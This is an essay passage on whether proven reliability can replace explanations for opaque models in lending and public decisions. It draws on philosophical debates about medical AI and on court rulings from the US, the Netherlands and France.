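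The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI models, published by the European Commission in July 2025, includes a documentation form that supplies some of the missing information. Suppliers use it to describe a model's structure, size, permitted uses, training process, and types and sources of data. Firms that build on the model receive only part of this, and only regulators can request the supplier's account of how and why it made its main design choices. The form does not cover how well the model judges loan applications, and completing it does not commit the supplier to keeping old versions of the model available. A lender could learn from the form that the training data included web pages, but not what the model learned from them about a particular neighbourhood.

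The April 2026 US guidance on model risk excludes generative AI. In a footnote, the FDIC and two other agencies leave each bank to decide which controls are suitable through its own risk management. Mortgage lenders have firmer obligations to Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the government-backed companies that buy many US home loans. According to Agarwal and colleagues, both companies now require lenders to document and oversee their AI systems, but their rules focus mainly on monitoring outcomes. A lender could follow these rules and still not notice that its model gives different reasons for refusing the same applicant when only the neighbourhood changes.

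## Whether proven reliability can stand in for reasons

A firm can test an opaque model thoroughly, find that it predicts well, and still be unable to say why it refused a particular applicant. Philosophers disagree about whether good evidence of reliability justifies using such a model. Courts have settled narrower versions of this dispute, and their answers depend largely on what the affected person needed to check.

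### The comparison with drugs

In 2019 the philosopher Alex John London defended opaque models in medicine by comparing them with drugs. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and they still aren't sure why lithium stabilises mood. Engineers can explain why a bridge will stand because they understand almost all the relevant causes. Doctors understand far fewer of the causes in their field, so London thinks they should trust careful testing over a plausible theory.

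Medical treatments based on plausible theories have done a lot of harm. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed removing more tissue would make breast cancer less likely to return, until clinical trials showed they were wrong. Researchers gave beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A to people at high risk of lung cancer, expecting to protect them, but stopped the trial early because cancer and deaths were more common among those who took the supplements. London concludes that a blanket preference for simpler, less accurate models is a "lethal prejudice" because some patients' diseases will go undetected.

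London's conditions are strict, however. He would limit each model to the specific task it was validated for and test it against standard care in trials that measure outcomes that matter to patients. Of the 1,357 medical AI devices in the census described earlier, only three had been tested on patient outcomes. London is therefore calling for evidence that device makers have rarely produced.

Both sides use the same example, a neural network that predicted deaths from pneumonia. It rated patients with asthma as safer than average because hospitals sent them straight to intensive care, where the extra treatment saved many of them. The researchers preferred a less accurate model they could read and correct. London replies that the network was right about who dies under standard care, and that the mistake would be to use it to decide who needs care. This is a fair point about the network, but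 someone first has to notice that its predictions don't suit that decision. A readable model makes this easier, as do records of how the patients in the data were treated.

Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard, in *The virtues of interpretable Medical AI*, answer London on practical grounds. Doctors may prefer a system they can interpret to a more accurate black box, which would help nobody if doctors avoided it. The strength of this reply depends on doctors' preferences, which may change as they get used to the technology.

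The comparison with drugs is weaker for loans. A patient who takes aspirin knows she got it because she had a headache. The unexplained part is how the pill relieves the pain. When an opaque model refuses a loan, the unexplained part is how the applicant's circumstances led to the decision, which is what she is asking. A patient also has reason to accept a treatment that usually works, because she and her doctor both want her to recover. The accuracy of a credit model mainly benefits the lender.

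Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021), in *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, add that aspirin always works in the same way, whereas many algorithms change as they receive new information. People also decide how an algorithm works, whereas aspirin's chemistry is a fact of nature that nobody has to answer for. A lender can therefore reasonably be expected to answer for its choice of inputs.

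### What makes a model reliable

Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, offer a more general defence called computational reliabilism. They argue that a person is justified in believing a model's output if a reliable process produced it, even if nobody can follow the process. A doctor may trust the chemotherapy dose that a model calculates, for example, if there is good evidence that the model usually gets doses right. That evidence can take four forms:

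- Verification and validation: developers compare the model's results with known solutions and with real data.
- Robustness analysis: they check whether a result reflects the core of the model or an accident of how they built it.
- Track record: similar methods have worked, or failed, in the past.
- Expert knowledge: specialists judge the model and its results.

The grounds that computational reliabilism gives for trusting a model overlap heavily with the performance records, sensitivity analysis and independent review that supervisors already accept. It is therefore, in effect, a philosophical case for accepting sensitivity analysis and documentation in place of full explanation.

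Durán and Jongsma also argue that explanation tools cannot replace proven reliability. If a second program describes how an opaque model reached its output, a doctor needs a reason to believe the description, and the second program may be just as opaque as the first. This is a good objection to LIME and similar tools that imitate a model, but it does not apply to a model that people can read directly, since no second program is involved. Véliz and colleagues point out that in one passage Durán and Jongsma call transparency necessary, though not sufficient, for establishing that a model is reliable, which is hard to reconcile with the rest of their article.

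High accuracy alone does not make a model reliable on this view. Durán (2025), in *Beyond transparency*, discusses a neural network that two computer scientists trained in 2016 to tell criminals from non-criminals by their faces, using more than 1,850 ID photos. It ranked the faces very well, with an area under the curve of 0.954. When they assigned the labels at random and retrained it, accuracy fell to 48%, so it had evidently found some real pattern in the photos. Durán still thinks the network's output does not justify believing that a person is a criminal, because its categories have no connection to what researchers know about crime.

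He therefore wants three kinds of evidence: technical performance, a sound basis in the knowledge of the field, and scrutiny by a wider community that can reject the results. The face classifier had only technical performance. But an explanation could have exposed the same fault, because a reviewer who learned that the classifier relied on the curve of a person's mouth would also have become suspicious.

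A model that is reliable in one place may also be unreliable in another. Durán cites IBM's Watson for Oncology, whose cancer treatment recommendations often differed from those of local doctors in South Korea and Denmark. Véliz and colleagues describe how a model can become unreliable over time. Suppose a diagnostic model learns that patients from a certain postcode tend to have severe cancer because of a toxic factory there. If the factory closes, the model may go on recommending surgery that those patients no longer need. Doctors will struggle to notice, because a patient who recovers after unnecessary surgery looks like a success.

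Durán accepts that evidence of reliability is provisional, but he does not say how much weight each kind should get. A supervisor therefore has no way to decide whether, for example, a long track record makes up for a weak robustness test. He also warns that even full documentation may not capture the informal judgements that went into a model. Still, his account requires more than a good test score, and a firm that met all of its requirements would have strong grounds for trusting its model in general.

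### The person who suffers the error

*In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms* (Durán, 2025) discusses an objection from the philosopher Paul Humphreys. Suppose a face recognition program almost always identifies the right suspect, then wrongly identifies one innocent person as having been at a crime scene. The error barely changes the program's success rate, but Humphreys thinks an error this serious can be enough reason to stop calling the program reliable.

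Durán finds the challenge compelling. He answers that such errors occur when some of the evidence for reliability was inadequate, incorrect or missing, and that people should suspend or revise their trust when they discover this. One of his examples is the Ariane 5 rocket, which destroyed itself about 37 seconds after launch. Its guidance software had worked well on Ariane 4, but Ariane 5 flew differently and produced a number too large for the space the program had set aside for it. The software's record on Ariane 4 was therefore inadequate evidence that it would work on Ariane 5, and formal verification would have found the fault.

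This reply helps a firm that wants to prevent the next error more than it helps a person who has suffered one. Suppose a lender decides 10,000 applications a year, and an audit finds that it handles 99% of them correctly, using accurate data and following its own policy. About 100 people have then been wronged, and the 99% figure doesn't show which ones. If all 100 complain, along with 300 people whose applications the lender handled properly, a lender that answers every complaint by citing its 99% record will be wrong in a quarter of the cases.

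These errors are different from predictions that did not come true. If a lender refuses everyone with a default risk above 12%, it will refuse an applicant whose true risk is 15%. She would probably have repaid, but the model made no mistake about her. The number of such cases therefore does not measure how many people the lender has treated wrongly. Nor is good calibration evidence that the lender was right to treat any particular applicant as it did.

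A defender of reliability can fairly reply that human decision-makers also make errors and often can't accurately explain their own reasons. This is a good argument against holding models to an impossible standard, but the lender still needs a way to find the 100 errors. That requires a log of each disputed decision and someone who can check the inputs and rerun the model. Such a check can succeed without a full explanation, but it provides evidence about one case, not about the model's overall reliability.

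Durán and Jongsma themselves do not think that reliability settles what to do. If a model reliably detects that a premature baby has a raised risk of a dangerous infection, one doctor might give antibiotics at once, while another might wait for symptoms because the drugs have side effects. Both can accept the prediction and say they are putting safety first. Véliz and colleagues worry that an opaque model may make such choices without anyone noticing. A program's recommendation of a course of chemotherapy may rest on a trade-off between a longer life and more pain, and a patient who cannot see this cannot object that she would have chosen differently.

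### Planning and contesting

*The Right to Explanation* (Vredenburgh, 2022) starts from the need of people subject to a decision for informed self-advocacy, which includes influencing the rules, planning how to meet them, and contesting mistakes or unfairness. People have a strong claim to these abilities in institutions that have power over them and that they can't realistically avoid. In 2009, for example, Washington, D.C. introduced a complex, proprietary model to help identify teachers to dismiss, and the dismissed teachers could find nobody to explain why they had lost their jobs. Even if the model had been very accurate, a teacher could not have learned from its accuracy what to do differently the next year.

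Vredenburgh also considers whether evidence of unfairness could replace explanations. Kyle Behm applied for a series of low-skilled jobs and was rejected every time. A friend told him that he had scored "red", the worst result, on a personality test. His father, a retired lawyer, filed a discrimination complaint, but most people would not know what such a score stood for or whether it was a sensible measure. Vredenburgh therefore wants institutions to give reasons for their rules and to provide free experts who can help people use those reasons.

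She argues that people need the rules in outline, the main reasons for them, and reliable information about what behaviour leads to the desired result, but not the detailed history of each decision. Her example is an Australian programme that looked for welfare overpayments by spreading each person's yearly income evenly over the year. This made seasonal workers appear to have earned money in periods when they had earned nothing. Once campaigners publicised the method, people could correct their debt notices without knowing anything more about how the programme had handled their own cases.

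A published design record could therefore meet much of this demand, provided the model has rules someone can state. For neural networks, Vredenburgh suggests describing the rules with a simpler model that imitates the original. Rudin's objection to imitations applies here too, and Vredenburgh acknowledges the risk of misleading explanations. When a decision has high stakes and imposes harms or withholds something people are entitled to, she would rule out an opaque procedure that leaves them unable to learn how to comply. She allows more abstract explanations when an institution hands out benefits.

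In *No right to an explanation*, Karlan and Kugelberg deny that people have a right to an explanation in most cases, including for a specific bureaucratic decision. An institution might protect people in other ways, such as having an independent person decide the case again. Vredenburgh answers that an appeal is of little use to people who cannot tell whether they have grounds for one. This seems right for mistakes people cannot see, such as a wrong entry in a credit file, though an automatic review of every refusal would weaken her point.

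### Whether readable models cost accuracy

Most of this dispute would matter little if readable models predicted as well as black boxes. Rudin argues that when many models fit the same data about equally well, at least one is likely to be simple. She proposes that, for certain high-stakes decisions, nobody should use a black box if a readable model performs as well. A milder proposal would require firms that introduce a black box to report how accurate a readable model would be. Supervisors could require a similar comparison before granting an explainability waiver.

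Blattner and colleagues' complex models predicted default more accurately than their logistic regression, which seems to be evidence against her view. But the complex models also used far more inputs, so some of the gap may come from the extra data, and logistic regression is not the best readable model available.

A stronger candidate is the generalised additive model, which fits a separate curve for each input and adds up the results. A person can read every curve and calculate any score. Some versions also include a few pairs of inputs, which would be enough to represent the example lender's surcharge. In a 2025 paper, Sven Kruschel and colleagues compared seven such models with seven other common types on 20 tabular datasets, using 68,500 model runs. They found no strict trade-off between accuracy and interpretability.

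Opaque models are improving too. In 2025, Noah Hollmann and colleagues presented TabPFN, a neural network pretrained on millions of artificial tables. On datasets of up to 10,000 rows, it clearly outperformed earlier methods, including the boosted trees that lenders often use. An average over many datasets doesn't show how much accuracy a particular lender would lose by choosing a readable model, so the lender has to build one and compare it with the opaque model on its own data. Even a small loss of accuracy could matter to a large bank, but the bank should then be able to state the size of the loss.

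Rudin's case for interpretable models is harder to make for images and text. A single pixel in an X-ray, unlike an applicant's income, has no meaning by itself, so a formula that listed the weight of every pixel would be useless to a doctor. Rudin points to neural networks that classify a picture by comparing parts of it with parts of training pictures, such as a bird's head with the heads of known species. A user can see which pictures the network matched, but not why it rated them as similar. For text, a lender can at least keep the scoring readable by using a language model only to extract the facts. Durán and Jongsma's suggestion that insisting on interpretable models might defeat the purpose of using AI is therefore more persuasive for scans than for loan applications.

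Making a model readable also doesn't resolve every complaint. People may be able to follow every rule, as with SCHUFA's new score, and still want the developers' reasons for each one.

### Where courts have drawn the line

#### Scores that nobody could check

In 2011 the Houston school district licensed a teacher evaluation system from the software company SAS. Courthouse News describes it as a proprietary algorithm that compared students' test results with the statewide average for their grade or course. The teachers' union and six teachers sued in April 2014, arguing that the district was depriving teachers of their jobs without due process, the fair procedure that the US Constitution guarantees.

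SAS kept its code secret and the district did not check the scores itself. Even the teachers' expert, who got limited access during the lawsuit, could not reproduce them. The district had told teachers that correcting one score would mean paying to rerun the analysis for the whole district, which might change everyone else's score.

The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Texas' *Amended Summary Judgment Opinion* (2017) treated the accuracy of teachers' scores and the fairness of the procedure as separate questions. The court rejected the argument that the scores were too unreliable to use, because the Constitution lets governments use blunt tools. But it let the claim of unfair procedure go to trial, because teachers had no meaningful way to verify their scores. The court did not order SAS to reveal its secrets. It said that if secrecy and due process were incompatible, the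 district would have to stop using the scores to dismiss people. The two sides settled that October, and the district agreed not to use such scores for dismissals as long as teachers could not verify them.

Better reliability statistics would not have helped the district with the procedural claim. The teachers needed a complete record of the data behind each score and an independent person able to recalculate it. A district could provide both even if no one could explain how the model works.

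#### Choices, data and assumptions

The Dutch ruling of 17 May 2017 concerned AERIUS, software that calculates how much nitrogen a farm or other project will deposit on protected nature areas. Authorities used it to decide on permits, and environmental groups challenged permits for livestock farms. The Council of State, the highest Dutch administrative court, warned that people who cannot see how such a program reaches its results are at an unfair disadvantage in court. It required the responsible ministers to publish the choices, data and assumptions behind the program in full, on time and without being asked. Benhadi (2019), in *Geautomatiseerde besluitvorming in het omgevingsrecht*, notes that writers in legal journals had discussed the nitrogen rulings at length but overlooked this part.

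A design record could meet this requirement if the authority published all of it. The file that the EU's AI Act requires would not be enough by itself, because the public cannot see it. It is less clear how the ruling would apply to a neural network, because its developers can publish their own choices, but training may have produced rules that nobody chose.

In 2019 the same court struck down the nitrogen programme because the authorities had counted on the benefits of conservation measures that were not yet certain. The fault lay in an assumption, so no test of the software's arithmetic would have found it. Opponents could challenge the assumption only if they knew about it.

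#### Decisions by algorithm alone

In decision 2018-765 DC of 12 June 2018, France's Constitutional Council reviewed a new data protection law that let public bodies make some individual decisions by algorithm alone. The Council accepted this only with safeguards. The public body must be able to explain to the person, in detail and in an intelligible form, how the algorithm processed their case. If it cannot disclose how the algorithm works without revealing protected secrets, it may not base the decision on the algorithm alone. It also may not rely solely on an algorithm that revises its own rules without the body's control and approval.

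A frozen neural network that staff validate before each update might satisfy the last of these conditions. The duty to explain is much harder to meet. A public body could rerun the network with altered inputs and tell the person how the result would have changed, but this describes how the network responds, not how it processed her case. But the rule applies only when no human takes part in the decision, so a body can avoid it by having an employee make the final decision.

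The table compares what each ruling would require of a public body with an opaque model.

| Ruling | What the person must get | Records | Sensitivity analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Houston, 2017 | A meaningful way to check her own score | Enough if they allow an independent recalculation | Not needed to check the calculation |
| AERIUS, 2017 | The choices, data and assumptions | Enough if complete and public | Useful for finding which assumptions matter most |
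| France, 2018 | A detailed, intelligible account of how the algorithm handled her case | Not enough alone | Helpful, but probably not enough |

#### Later and contrary rulings

Dutch courts have extended the AERIUS approach. In August 2018 the Dutch Supreme Court applied it to automated home valuations for tax, so that owners could check the data and assumptions behind them. In February 2020 a court in The Hague struck down the law behind SyRI, a government system that flagged people for possible welfare fraud. The state had refused to disclose the risk model, partly because people might change their behaviour to avoid detection. The court found the system too opaque to check and held that the law violated the right to private life.

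US courts have been more tolerant of opaque models when a person makes the final decision. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consider COMPAS scores at sentencing, although the defendant could not see how the program weighed its inputs. The court noted that he could check much of the information about him for accuracy. It required warnings about the program's limits and held that a score may not be the deciding factor in a sentence.

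That condition, like the French one, depends on how much the human actually decides. A judge or official who almost always follows the score may satisfy the rule formally but not in substance. Only a record of how often people depart from the score, and why, would help a court tell whether this is happening.

These rulings apply only to public bodies, but the EU court's judgment in C-203/22 covers private lenders. The court suggested that it may be enough to tell a person how different data would have changed the result, which gives sensitivity analysis a larger role than the French Council gave it.
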